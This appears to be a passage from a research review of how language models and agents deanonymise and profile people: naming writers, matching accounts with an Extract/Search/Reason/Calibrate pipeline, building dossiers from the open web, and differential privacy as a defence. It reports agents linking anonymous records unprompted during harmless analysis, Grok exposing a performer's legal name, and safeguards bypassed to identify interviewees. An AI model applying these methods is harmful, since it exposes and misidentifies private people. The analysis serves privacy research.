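A model's stated confidence can help an attacker decide which answers to trust. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker who kept only these answers would still have about 80% of the model's correct names. At the same threshold, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right only about half the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 7% of the time.

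The 87% applies to a sample with many recognisable writers. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 5% of the texts whose writers it couldn't correctly name. If it made such errors at the same rate on 1,000 texts, only 10 of them by writers it could recognise, it would give about 8 correct names and 45 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. A stricter threshold would help, since only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

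A model that fails to identify a writer can still name people close to them. *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, by Mills, discusses a test by Piper on chat messages from a friend who had written little online. Claude failed to name the friend but guessed two people from the same chat channel, both close friends of hers. People pick up writing habits from those around them, so a wrong guess may lead an investigator to the writer's social circle, but the investigator may then accuse the wrong person in it.

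The models rarely declined to answer. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of texts in the main experiments. When Fable 5.2 refused, it most often cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through one service and for 323 through another. This difference suggests that developers could make models refuse more often.

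### Who the results apply to

The people in these tests are much easier to recognise than most. ICML reviewers are machine learning researchers with papers, talks and often blogs online. The Reddit comments came from 32 forums selected for long posts, and each had at least 200 words. A few very active users also raised the average. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 31% of comments, but its accuracy was 24% when each user counted equally.

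Even so, about two-thirds of the public stories and Reddit comments, and a slightly smaller share of the public reviews, were by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated below the middle of its familiarity scale. It named the writers of 0.7% of those stories, 2.5% of the reviews and 4.2% of the comments. People who have published nothing under a name or a lasting username are even harder to recognise, and their risk of being named from a single text is currently close to zero.

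The Reddit result is also limited because the models were asked to guess the usernames people had posted under, not their real names. A person who opens a second account to discuss an illness may write differently there, and the researchers excluded comments with sensitive disclosures. The ICML reviews are better evidence about people who expect to stay anonymous, because the reviewers knew that the authors would not learn their names.

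Attribute inference works even when the writer is not famous. Staab and colleagues picked Reddit users at random from forums where people tend to mention personal details, and checked that the models had not memorised the comments. An unknown writer's posts can reveal a city, an age and a job, which are enough to start searching a database of named profiles.

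## Matching pseudonymous accounts to named profiles

Researchers treat finding an unknown writer among named profiles as a matching problem. The attacker has one profile, called the query, and a pool of candidate profiles from another source, and must either pick the candidate that belongs to the same person or abstain. Computers could do this before language models existed, but only with data arranged in rows and columns.

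### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. For the contest, it published 100 million dated ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, after removing names and other customer details. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

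Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, along with rough ratings and dates, perhaps from a chat at work. The algorithm gives every record *r* in the dataset a score:

score(*r*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ(*r*), with *w*ᵢ = 1 / log(*n*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. The similarity *s*ᵢ increases as the record's rating and date for film *i* get closer to what the attacker knows. *n*ᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated that film. A film with 100 raters therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, because a match on an obscure film is less likely to be a coincidence.

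The algorithm accepts the best record only if it clearly stands out from the runner-up:

(best score − second-best score) / σ > 1.5

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match. The attack needs this rule because seven out of eight Netflix customers were not in the dataset at all. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm usually reported, correctly, that the record was missing.

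The attack singled out 99% of records using eight films, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two films were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. A few details are enough because viewing histories differ so much that most subscribers had no close match in the dataset, even on the list of films alone.

These figures come from simulated attackers, whose knowledge the researchers took from the records themselves. Their test with outside information used only a few dozen public profiles from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). It produced two strong matches, which they could not confirm. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one case and 15 in the other. One of the matched records suggested political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not reveal.

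The attack works only if each fact is in its own field, such as film, rating or date. A forum post with a passing complaint about a film has no such fields, so someone would have to read all the posts and fill in the fields, then design new ones for the next website.

### Four stages from posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and used language models in each part of it. Their pipeline has four stages: Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate.

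In the Extract step, a model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile of the person, covering details such as work, location, family and hobbies. This step doesn't need structured data, so the same procedure works on film reviews, job histories or political arguments.

Search turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two profiles **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

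similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The Netflix score counted a match only when both records contained the same film. Embeddings can also link a profile that mentions a paediatric nurse to one that describes night shifts on a children's ward.

The most similar candidate is often wrong, but the right one tends to rank close behind. In one of the Reddit tests, the true match ranked first for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%. The Netflix attack could return only the top record, whereas in the Reason stage a model reads the whole shortlist and picks a candidate. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checked the chosen candidate against the query more carefully.

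The Calibrate step selects which proposed matches to accept, as the threshold of 1.5 standard deviations did in the Netflix attack. One method is to ask the model for a confidence score and discard every match below a threshold. The other is a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compares two proposed matches and judges which is more plausible, and the results are used to rank them all. A tournament is useful only to an attacker with many targets.

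*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides separate evidence that models' stated confidence can be used to filter out wrong answers. It tested agents that try to name the subject of an interview. Keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest set-ups with web search. But the same confidence label corresponded to different accuracy in different models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it reported "very high" confidence and only 44% when it reported "high". An attacker therefore has to set the threshold for each model, using cases with known answers.

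### Results on three datasets

Testing account matching on anonymous people would expose them, and Lermen and colleagues note that nobody could check the answers. The researchers instead used accounts whose owners were already known, or split one person's account in two and tried to match the halves. The table shows recall at a fixed precision when every query has a true match among the candidates.

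| Test | Queries | Candidates | Adapted Netflix attack, 99% precision | Pipeline, 99% precision | Pipeline, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit histories split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The first row covers people whose biographies on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from the Hacker News data, then used each LinkedIn profile to look for the same person's forum account, as a stalker or an employer might. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. This attack ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people.

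Search alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and adding the Reason stage raised this to 45.1%. Reasoning accounts for most of the gain, both by choosing better candidates and by providing a much better measure of confidence. The search-only version measured confidence by the gap between the top two similarities, while the other version used the model's own confidence score. At 90% precision, recall rose less, from 26.3% to 54.2%.

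The 45.1% figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so a few cases can change the figure substantially. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for what appears to be the same setting.

The film test used people who had posted in Reddit's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. A model turned their posts into lists of titles with estimated ratings and dates. Both methods worked from these lists, so the gain in recall from 0% to 2.8% comes from better matching, not from extracting better information from the posts. Recall was lower than in the Netflix case, where two films identified 68% of subscribers, because the attacker there knew exact ratings and nearly exact dates. Here a model had guessed the ratings from the tone of a comment. Nearly half of the users also had only one film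 in common between their two sets of posts. Among the 241 users with ten or more in common, recall was 17.0% at 99% precision and 48.1% at 90% precision.

For the remaining test, the researchers split each user's Reddit history into two halves of at least 100 comments each, and removed a year of comments between them so that they would not cover the same news. Calibration made the largest difference in this test. At 99% precision, search alone had a recall of 16.0%, choosing from a shortlist raised it to 20.3%, and calibrating with a tournament raised it to 38.4%. On the film data, a tournament did worse than the model's own confidence scores, although it also used a weaker model.

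All these results come from models that were current in late 2025. In the Hacker News test, more reasoning effort raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, so the same design would probably find more people with today's models.

### Larger pools and rarer matches

A real platform has far more users than these tests had candidates. Lermen and colleagues varied the number of Hacker News candidates *N* and fitted a line to recall at 90% precision:

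recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

On the trend line, recall falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in the candidate pool. Measured recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000, and the line predicts 45% with a million and 27% with 100 million. The last prediction is little more than a guess, because it is for a pool over a thousand times larger than any tested. But the measured decline is slow, so a large pool alone evidently offers limited protection.

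The base rate is a bigger obstacle. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and an attacker usually can't tell in advance who does. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the pipeline makes a wrong guess for about 0.46% of queries. Suppose that this rate stays the same whether or not a query has a true match. For 10,000 queries, the outcome would be:

| Queries with a true match | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
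|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 226 | 46 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 46 | 50% |

Assuming that the right account is in the candidate pool may overstate the attacker's chances of success. The right account often ranks above similar ones, but if it is missing, one of those may rank first. Each wrong match attributes someone else's posts to a real person. Digital Watch's *Hackers can use AI to de-anonymise social media accounts* reports experts' warnings that such errors could implicate innocent people.

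Lermen and colleagues approach the same problem from the other side. They write precision as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

where π is the share of queries with a true match and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of matchable queries that get a wrong guess, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable queries that get any guess at all. The table above holds the confidence threshold still and lets precision fall. They instead raise the threshold as matches become rarer, which keeps precision at 90% and lets recall fall.

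The test on the split Reddit histories used the pipeline without its tournament and added 5,000 users who had no match in the pool. Recall dropped from 47.8% when every query had a match to about 9% when only one in 10,000 did. The researchers conclude that the attack could still find some people even when almost nobody has a match in the pool.

The test was too small to support the figure for one in 10,000. When only one query in 10,000 has a match, 90% precision at 9% recall requires false guesses on no more than about one in a million unmatchable queries. The experiment had only 5,000 such queries, so it must have produced no false guesses at that threshold. But zero out of 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to around 1.5%. The experiment does show that about 9% of the matchable users stood out more clearly than any of the 5,000 unmatchable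 ones. An attacker also needs a decent estimate of the base rate to set the threshold.

### People who had linked their own accounts

People who link a forum account to a LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they may mention their employer or home town more freely than someone who relies on a pseudonym. The researchers' clean-up removed direct identifiers but left in employers, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Splitting a Reddit account in two avoids selecting people who advertise their identity but creates another problem, because someone posting under one username has no reason to make the two halves look different.

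Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated attacker will not guess when a profile is vague. They therefore focus on results with very few false positives.

This is a reasonable argument about wrong guesses, but it doesn't show that precision would stay high, because precision also depends on how many guesses are right. If wrong guesses stayed at 0.46% of queries and recall among careful users were 1%, precision would be about 68%, even if all of them had a match in the pool. Careful users may also post false details about themselves, which could push the error rate up. The researchers add that the method worked in several settings. That is good evidence that matching can work, but recall ranged from 2.8% to 45.1%, so it is hard to estimate from these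 results how often matching would work on people who are hiding.

The models may also have recognised some users from training, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most training corpora. Lermen and colleagues reply that memorisation alone can't explain why more reasoning improved the results. But recognition may still have helped, since Desai and colleagues found that models can name the users behind some Reddit comments without a candidate list. It is therefore hard to tell how much recognition and reasoning each contributed. The difference matters mainly for people on sites that developers leave out of their corpora, who would be safer if the matches depended largely on recognition.

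Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied whether a chatbot company could connect messages to customers it already knew when an intermediary service passed them on without account details. They used real conversations with chatbots and coding assistants. To establish which conversations came from the same user, they used technical records, such as scrambled network addresses, or accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, rather than relying on people who had linked their own accounts. Some users had no earlier conversations on file, so the correct result for them was no match.

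The attack compared embeddings and had no reasoning stage. Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly matched 10% of the users with no history. At that threshold, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known users of coding assistants, but for at most about 10% of the known users of general chatbots. The coding group had only about 30 people, who probably stood out because programmers return to the same project repeatedly. For the chatbot users, the result would be almost useless in practice, because if half of all users had a history, the attack would wrongly match as many people as it correctly identified. The conversations were short, with a median of 45 words, and an attack with a reasoning stage might do better.

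### Linkage during harmless analysis

Matching no longer requires a purpose-built pipeline. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave general-purpose agents 1,000 Netflix records and a few noisy ratings from one of them, with plain-language instructions to find that record. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original algorithm and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5, whose results varied widely between runs. With eight ratings, both models and the algorithm were right at least 97% of the time. The measure does not penalise wrong guesses, so it favours an agent that always picks a record over an algorithm that abstains when the top two records are close.

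Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents link anonymous records to named people without being asked. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, two of them distinctive enough to identify that person. In one example, a company has purchase records for known customers and a log of anonymous product reviews. The user may make a harmless request, to find out whether people who write reviews also spend more. Alternatively, the user may ask the agent to find any customer who appears in both tables, or to find one particular customer among the anonymous reviewers.

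The table shows how often each agent connected the right person to the anonymous record, averaged over 60 cases per request.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified the person in about three-quarters of the harmless cases, apparently because joining the tables record by record was a convenient way to answer the question. GPT-5 was almost as good at linking when asked but seldom did it otherwise, so the difference in the harmless cases reflects the agents' default behaviour more than their ability. A market analyst who doesn't care who wrote a review could therefore receive the reviewer's identity in the answer.

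The agents rarely refused the two explicit requests. GPT-5 refused most often, in a quarter of cases, when the user named a target and the shared information concerned times and places. The researchers suggest that this combination looks more like tracking someone. A general instruction not to link records cut Claude's rate in the harmless cases from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the analysis fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked for a particular person, the same instruction lowered that score from 0.99 to 0.45, because Claude also refused legitimate parts of the work.

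InferLink is much easier than matching real accounts because it has only ten records to search, a match always exists and no two people are nearly alike. The benchmark can show that an agent tends to link people unprompted, but not how often it would do so, or pick the wrong person, in a company's real files.

Ko and colleagues tried a harder task with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 under numbers instead of names. They chose 40 histories with many recurring clues and no obvious self-identification, and gave them to an agent that could search the web. It made 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public sources, though they had no definitive list of the users' identities. The agent had to find candidates itself. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent that does this, built to compile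 dossiers on people from the open web.

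## Agents that investigate a person on the open web

An agent on the open web has to find its own candidates through search engines and any other service it can query, rather than search a ready-made pool of profiles, and the right person may not be findable there. Researchers have set agents two tasks of this kind. In naming, the agent starts from a pseudonymous account or an unsigned document and tries to work out who wrote it, which threatens people who rely on a pseudonym. In profiling, it starts from a known person, usually a name and an employer, and collects whatever else it can. Profiling can affect anyone whose name appears online, including people who never post.

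### How an investigation proceeds

The agent reads its starting material, lists the facts that might narrow down who the person is, and searches for people who fit some of them. It then checks each candidate against the remaining facts and either gives a name or abstains. Each result can prompt a new search, so the agent can follow leads that nobody planned for.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who posts a screenshot of an email accepting a paper for a security conference. The student masks the personal details but mentions that it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city it was posted from, which has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers includes authors' affiliations, so an agent can look for a first author from that university, even though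 no single post or list identifies the student.

If two first authors on the list came from that university, the agent would need a clue it had not already used to choose between them. Suppose that 20 people fit everything the agent searched for. Checking them against the same search terms again would rule out nobody, but checking them against a new fact that is true of one person in ten would leave the right person and about two of the 19 others.

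### Naming the owners of forum accounts

Lermen and colleagues, whose matching pipeline searched a fixed set of profiles, also tested agents on the open web. They again chose Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, this time 338 of them, and removed direct identifiers. The agent received a summary of each user's comments and submissions, searched the web, and had to name the user or abstain.

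It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90% (95% confidence interval: 86% to 93%). It abstained for another 86, and the published figures don't account for the one remaining user. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people who discussed their careers, recall was 25% to 52% and precision 72% to 90%.

The matching pipeline had a recall of 54% at 90% precision on Hacker News, but this is hard to compare with the agent's result. The pipeline worked in the opposite direction, from a LinkedIn profile to a forum account, and had an adjustable threshold, while the agent experiment produced a single combination of precision and recall. The researchers also couldn't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, because the details of how the search systems work are not public.

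Lermen and colleagues consider these profiles much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. As with the matching pipeline, recall and precision could be much lower for people who guard their identity.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test the agent on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really anonymous. However, CyberScoop reports that Grok, an ordinary chatbot made by xAI, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. The performer said that her legal name became public only after this, and that other AI tools then spread her details across the web. This case shows that a single chatbot answer can expose someone who has kept their legal name private for years, but not how often this happens.

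### Scientists in the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 125 scientists how they use AI in their research, then published the transcripts with some details redacted. These scientists had not linked the interviews to their names, so they are a more realistic test than the Hacker News users.

Lermen and colleagues report that Li had earlier bypassed models' safeguards and used agents with web search to connect projects described in the transcripts to published papers. Li identified six people from 24 transcripts. Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or abstained for the other 22. Lermen's team judged nine of the 11 identifications to be correct.

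They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found. But they matched 27% of the transcripts they tried, compared with Li's 25%, so the higher count mostly reflects a larger sample. The nine matches are also only 7% of all 125 scientists, though the agent tried only some of them.

Nobody could check the names against a list, so the researchers compared each transcript with the named scientist's public record. They rejected two matches because they found a contradiction. Finding no contradiction is weaker evidence that a match is right, because several people usually work on the same project and an agent that has found the right paper can still pick the wrong co-author. The human check also relied on some of the same clues as the agent's search. Asking the scientists would give a better answer, but it would mean telling people who had been promised some privacy that a stranger might know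 who they were. Lermen and colleagues accept that neither their accuracy nor Li's can be fully verified.

Even if all their judgments were right, 11 answers are too few to measure precision well. Nine of 11 is 82%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%.

Scientists are also unusually easy to identify from a description of their work, because they publish it under their names. If a nurse or a warehouse worker described a typical week to an interviewer, the description would fit thousands of people, and no public index lists what each of them did.

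### Dossiers on consenting volunteers

A great advantage of profiling as a research design is that the person profiled can say whether the results are true. In the largest of these studies, Paleka and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and asked volunteers to evaluate the dossiers about themselves.

According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, the agent needs only a name and enough detail to rule out others who share it. It searches social media, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that look people up in past data leaks, so "open source" covers more than what people chose to publish. About 140 volunteers took part, and 89 read their whole dossier and completed a questionnaire.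 The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce.

Some of the findings were intimate. In one dossier, the agent pieced together the timelines of two relationships and found that they overlapped, which the volunteer said "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". It worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. It connected a woman with her father, a colonel, although she said neither of them had ever written publicly about the connection. It also found that one volunteer's father had disappeared years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Some clues came from technical traces, such as the time zones recorded when programmers save changes to their code.

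Paleka and colleagues chose these examples because they are surprising, and write that the agent finds such things only occasionally. The questionnaire gives a better idea of a typical dossier. Antipov reports that volunteers rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% thought at least one fact was extremely difficult to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Of the volunteers, 27% considered the potential for harm high.

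Roughly 50 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire. Their dossiers may have been duller or more upsetting than the others, but the results are fairly robust to these missing answers. Even if the agent had found nothing difficult about any of these people, it would still have found something difficult about half or so of all the volunteers, and 17% of all the volunteers would still have rated the potential harm as high.

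### Professional investigators and the price of a search

Paleka and colleagues also compared the agent with three professional investigators. Both sides answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov gives their average rate as $72 an hour.

| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
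|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that none of them could.

The comparison covers only seven people, and questions about the same person are likely to be easy or hard together, depending on how much about them is online. Its 88 questions therefore provide much less evidence than one question on each of 88 people would. The rules also excluded much of an investigator's normal work, such as interviewing witnesses, visiting places and consulting records that are not online. With more time and the freedom to do such work, an investigator might find things that no agent could. But for searches done entirely at a desk, the cost difference is so large that the agent would still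 be much cheaper even if the study had overstated the difference several times over.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times as much as the agent. These estimates are weaker evidence than the direct comparison because most people have little idea how long an investigation takes.

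Lower costs make it worthwhile to investigate more people. The 88 questions came to about 13 per volunteer, and asking as many about each of 1,000 job applicants would cost an employer about $284,000 at the investigators' price and $16,000 at the agent's. Courts have for some time recognised practical obscurity, where public information is hard to find, as a form of privacy. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. The notice was public, but the search engine had made it easy to find and to combine with other facts about him.

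### Errors in a convincing dossier

Antipov reports that nearly 97% of participants found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In a detailed check of dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. The remaining 95% or so were right, which is better than a rating of 8.2 out of 10 might suggest. Perhaps the volunteers also marked dossiers down for wrong emphasis, or one serious mistake outweighed many correct details.

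According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 13% of the false statements could have caused serious harm. That is about one in 250 of all statements. If a typical statement takes 25 words, a dossier contains about 500, including 15 false ones, about two of which could be seriously harmful.

In one dossier, the agent mistook a Facebook page made for a family's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could destroy a career. A reader who has confirmed a dozen facts in a dossier is likely to trust the next one too. A dossier contains hundreds of claims to check, compared with one when an agent is used to name a forum user, and checking them all would use up much of the time the agent saved.

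A person who knows they may be a target might plant false details. 爱范儿 describes a test with one volunteer, who thanked an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its dossier that the target was engaging in deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was that the agent spent 5% more of its budget on checking. Other people might plant better decoys, but the test suggests that scattered small lies are a poor defence when older or independent sources contradict them.

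Paleka and colleagues withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse. In the final questionnaire, 42% of participants said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help.

### Cheaper profiles and unnamed targets

Chen and colleagues tested a cheaper agent, IcebergExplorer, which starts from a person's full name and affiliation. They report that over 90% of the facts it collected were accurate, that it took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3 per person, and that it outperformed human analysts.

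Paleka and colleagues sort what the agent finds into three tiers. Direct identifiers, such as an email address, appear in plain text that an ordinary search can find. Inferred information is implied by a single source but not stated there. Aggregated information, like the name of the student with the conference paper, emerges only when the agent combines several sources. The tiers are useful because accuracy, the share of a profile that is true, can make a harmless profile look impressive. An agent that copied ten facts from someone's university page would be completely accurate and reveal nothing new. The study's 88 questions measure how much of what an investigator wanted to know the agent could find.

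Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, studied people whose names the agent was not given. Their system, AutoProfiler, reads the public posts behind a username and infers as much as it can about the writer, without searching the web. They found that asking a model to profile someone from all their posts at once worked poorly, because most posts reveal nothing and some contradict each other. So they divided the work among four agents. One plans the next step, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one infers personal details with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and one merges these into the profile and resolves contradictions.

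The researchers ran this system with GPT-4 on 250 active Reddit users. Two of them independently judged 1,000 of its inferences and counted an inference as correct only if both agreed. Every inference with a confidence of 4 or 5 met this standard, and these made up over 98% of the total. The researchers discarded the rest, which left an average of 86 different details per user. In one case, the agent inferred something about a user's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car. Du and colleagues estimate that the system worked over 120 times as fast as human profilers, at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

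Agreement between a model and human judges does not prove that an inference is true, and the same limitation applies to the labels Staab and colleagues assigned by hand to Reddit users. Du and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 220 Twitter users who were verified or had public profiles, whose details they could check elsewhere, and on 300 invented users with known traits. The correct answers are more reliable in these tests, but the subjects are less typical, since public figures have less reason to be discreet and invented users exist only in the dataset.

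AutoProfiler does not name the people it profiles. Du and colleagues left that step out for ethical reasons and because it would be hard to evaluate. But AutoProfiler's output is much like the profile that Lermen and colleagues gave their agent to search with, so someone could profile a person with one kind of system, identify them by name with the other, and then build a dossier on them.

The table compares what each agent had to work with and what its designers counted as a correct answer.

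| Study | Starting point | What the agent could use | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, forum accounts | Summary of posts without direct identifiers | Web search | The name on the linked LinkedIn profile |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | Partly redacted transcript | Web search | A name the researchers judged to fit |
| Paleka and colleagues | Name and distinguishing details | Web search, registers, photographs, paid databases | Facts about consenting volunteers |
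| Chen and colleagues | Name and affiliation | Public web pages | A true fact about the person |
| Du and colleagues, Reddit | Username | The user's own posts | An inference that two researchers accepted |

### Profiling by ordinary search tools

General-purpose AI tools can compile a basic profile of someone. *Position* (2025) cites the AI search on Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, which retrieves and summarises people's posts. It also mentions reports of research agents exposing the former names of transgender people and the names of pets, which many people use as answers to security questions. Only 0.2% of the published privacy research it surveyed dealt with this kind of aggregation. A search can also start from a photograph. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview is testing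 a tool that adds possible addresses, employers and social accounts to a face match.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large social platforms and apps with built-in AI features. Half explicitly used what people had published as source material for their models' answers. In several incidents the researchers examined, AI search tools kept showing profiles built from posts that users had deleted, sometimes with phone numbers. When the researchers reported this to the platforms, some did not reply and only one indicated that it meant to fix the problem.

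They also analysed the reaction to a case in which AI search tools had compiled information about students. Many of the 2,159 comments on the post about it expressed helplessness. The individual facts, such as names and schools, had often been public already, but people were upset that a stranger could now get them all together. Comments on a popular post about a privacy scandal come mostly from people who care about it, so they are better evidence of why people object than of how many do.

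### From the people tested to an average person

How much an agent finds depends on how much information about the person is online. The Reddit users in the AutoProfiler study had posted an average of 857 times, at about 42 words each, or about 36,000 words per person. Someone who has left 20 comments of that length has written 840 words, too few to reveal 86 personal details unintentionally. The Hacker News users had public careers, often in technology, and the interviewed scientists had publications. Chen and colleagues started from a name and affiliation, which are easiest to obtain for academics because their details appear on sites such as Google Scholar.

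Profiling a known person depends less on what that person has written than naming an anonymous one does. Universities announce prizewinners, employers introduce new staff, sports clubs publish results, and relatives post wedding photographs. Chen and colleagues note that these publishers rarely see any harm in this and are reluctant to take old pages down. The woman whose father was a colonel had not made the connection public herself. An agent may therefore compile a long dossier on someone with no social media accounts, especially in a country that puts property or company registers online. A common name offers some protection, because the agent has to separate the person's traces from those of everyone else with that name. But it also makes the dossier more likely to include someone else's debts or convictions.

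A random sample of the public would give a better estimate, but it is hard to obtain, since investigating people without their consent is what the research warns about. If researchers ask for consent, people hiding from a violent former partner will probably refuse, and people with affairs or criminal records may too. Volunteers may be people who feel they have little to hide, in which case the dossiers would understate how much harm an agent could do to others. They may also, or instead, be people with large online footprints who are curious about them, in which case the dossiers would overstate how much an agent could find about others.

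The volunteer study is still the best guide to what happens when someone with an ordinary amount of money investigates a named person, because it tested the whole investigation and the people investigated checked the answers. The naming experiments support the narrower claim that an agent can often identify people who have described their work or careers in detail. None of these experiments gives a usable estimate of the risk to someone who posts rarely under a pseudonym and doesn't mention their job, town or friends.

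## Differential privacy in pretraining

Extraction and membership inference depend on what training leaves in a model's weights, whereas agents that search the web use whatever is online at the time. A developer can therefore limit extraction and membership inference by training the model differently. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of training data can change the finished model. It also makes the model less capable, and it protects people much less if their data is spread over many texts.

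### What the guarantee means

Take two training corpora, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain document. Training involves random choices, so each corpus could produce many different models, some more probable than others. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

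Differentially private training has almost the same probability of producing any given model whether or not a particular document is in the training data. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project explains in *Differential Privacy* that this guarantee holds for any dataset and any individual, however unusual their details. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

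The first number, ε, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. For ε = 2, exp(ε) is about 7.4, so a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 7.4% of members. This limit applies to every possible test and every document, including the rare one that an ordinary model would memorise from a single page. It may seem loose because the OLMo 2 test with an ideal reference model caught only 3.8% to 8.8% of documents that an ordinary model had trained on once, but those figures are averages for one family of tests.

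The second number, δ, allows for unlikely outcomes in which the ratio is larger. It must be very small, because a method that publishes in full one random record from a set of *N* satisfies the definition with δ = 1/*N*.

The definition also limits extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, start from κ, the chance that an attacker would guess a secret without the model. When κ is small, their limit is

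chance of extraction ≤ exp(ε) × κ + δ

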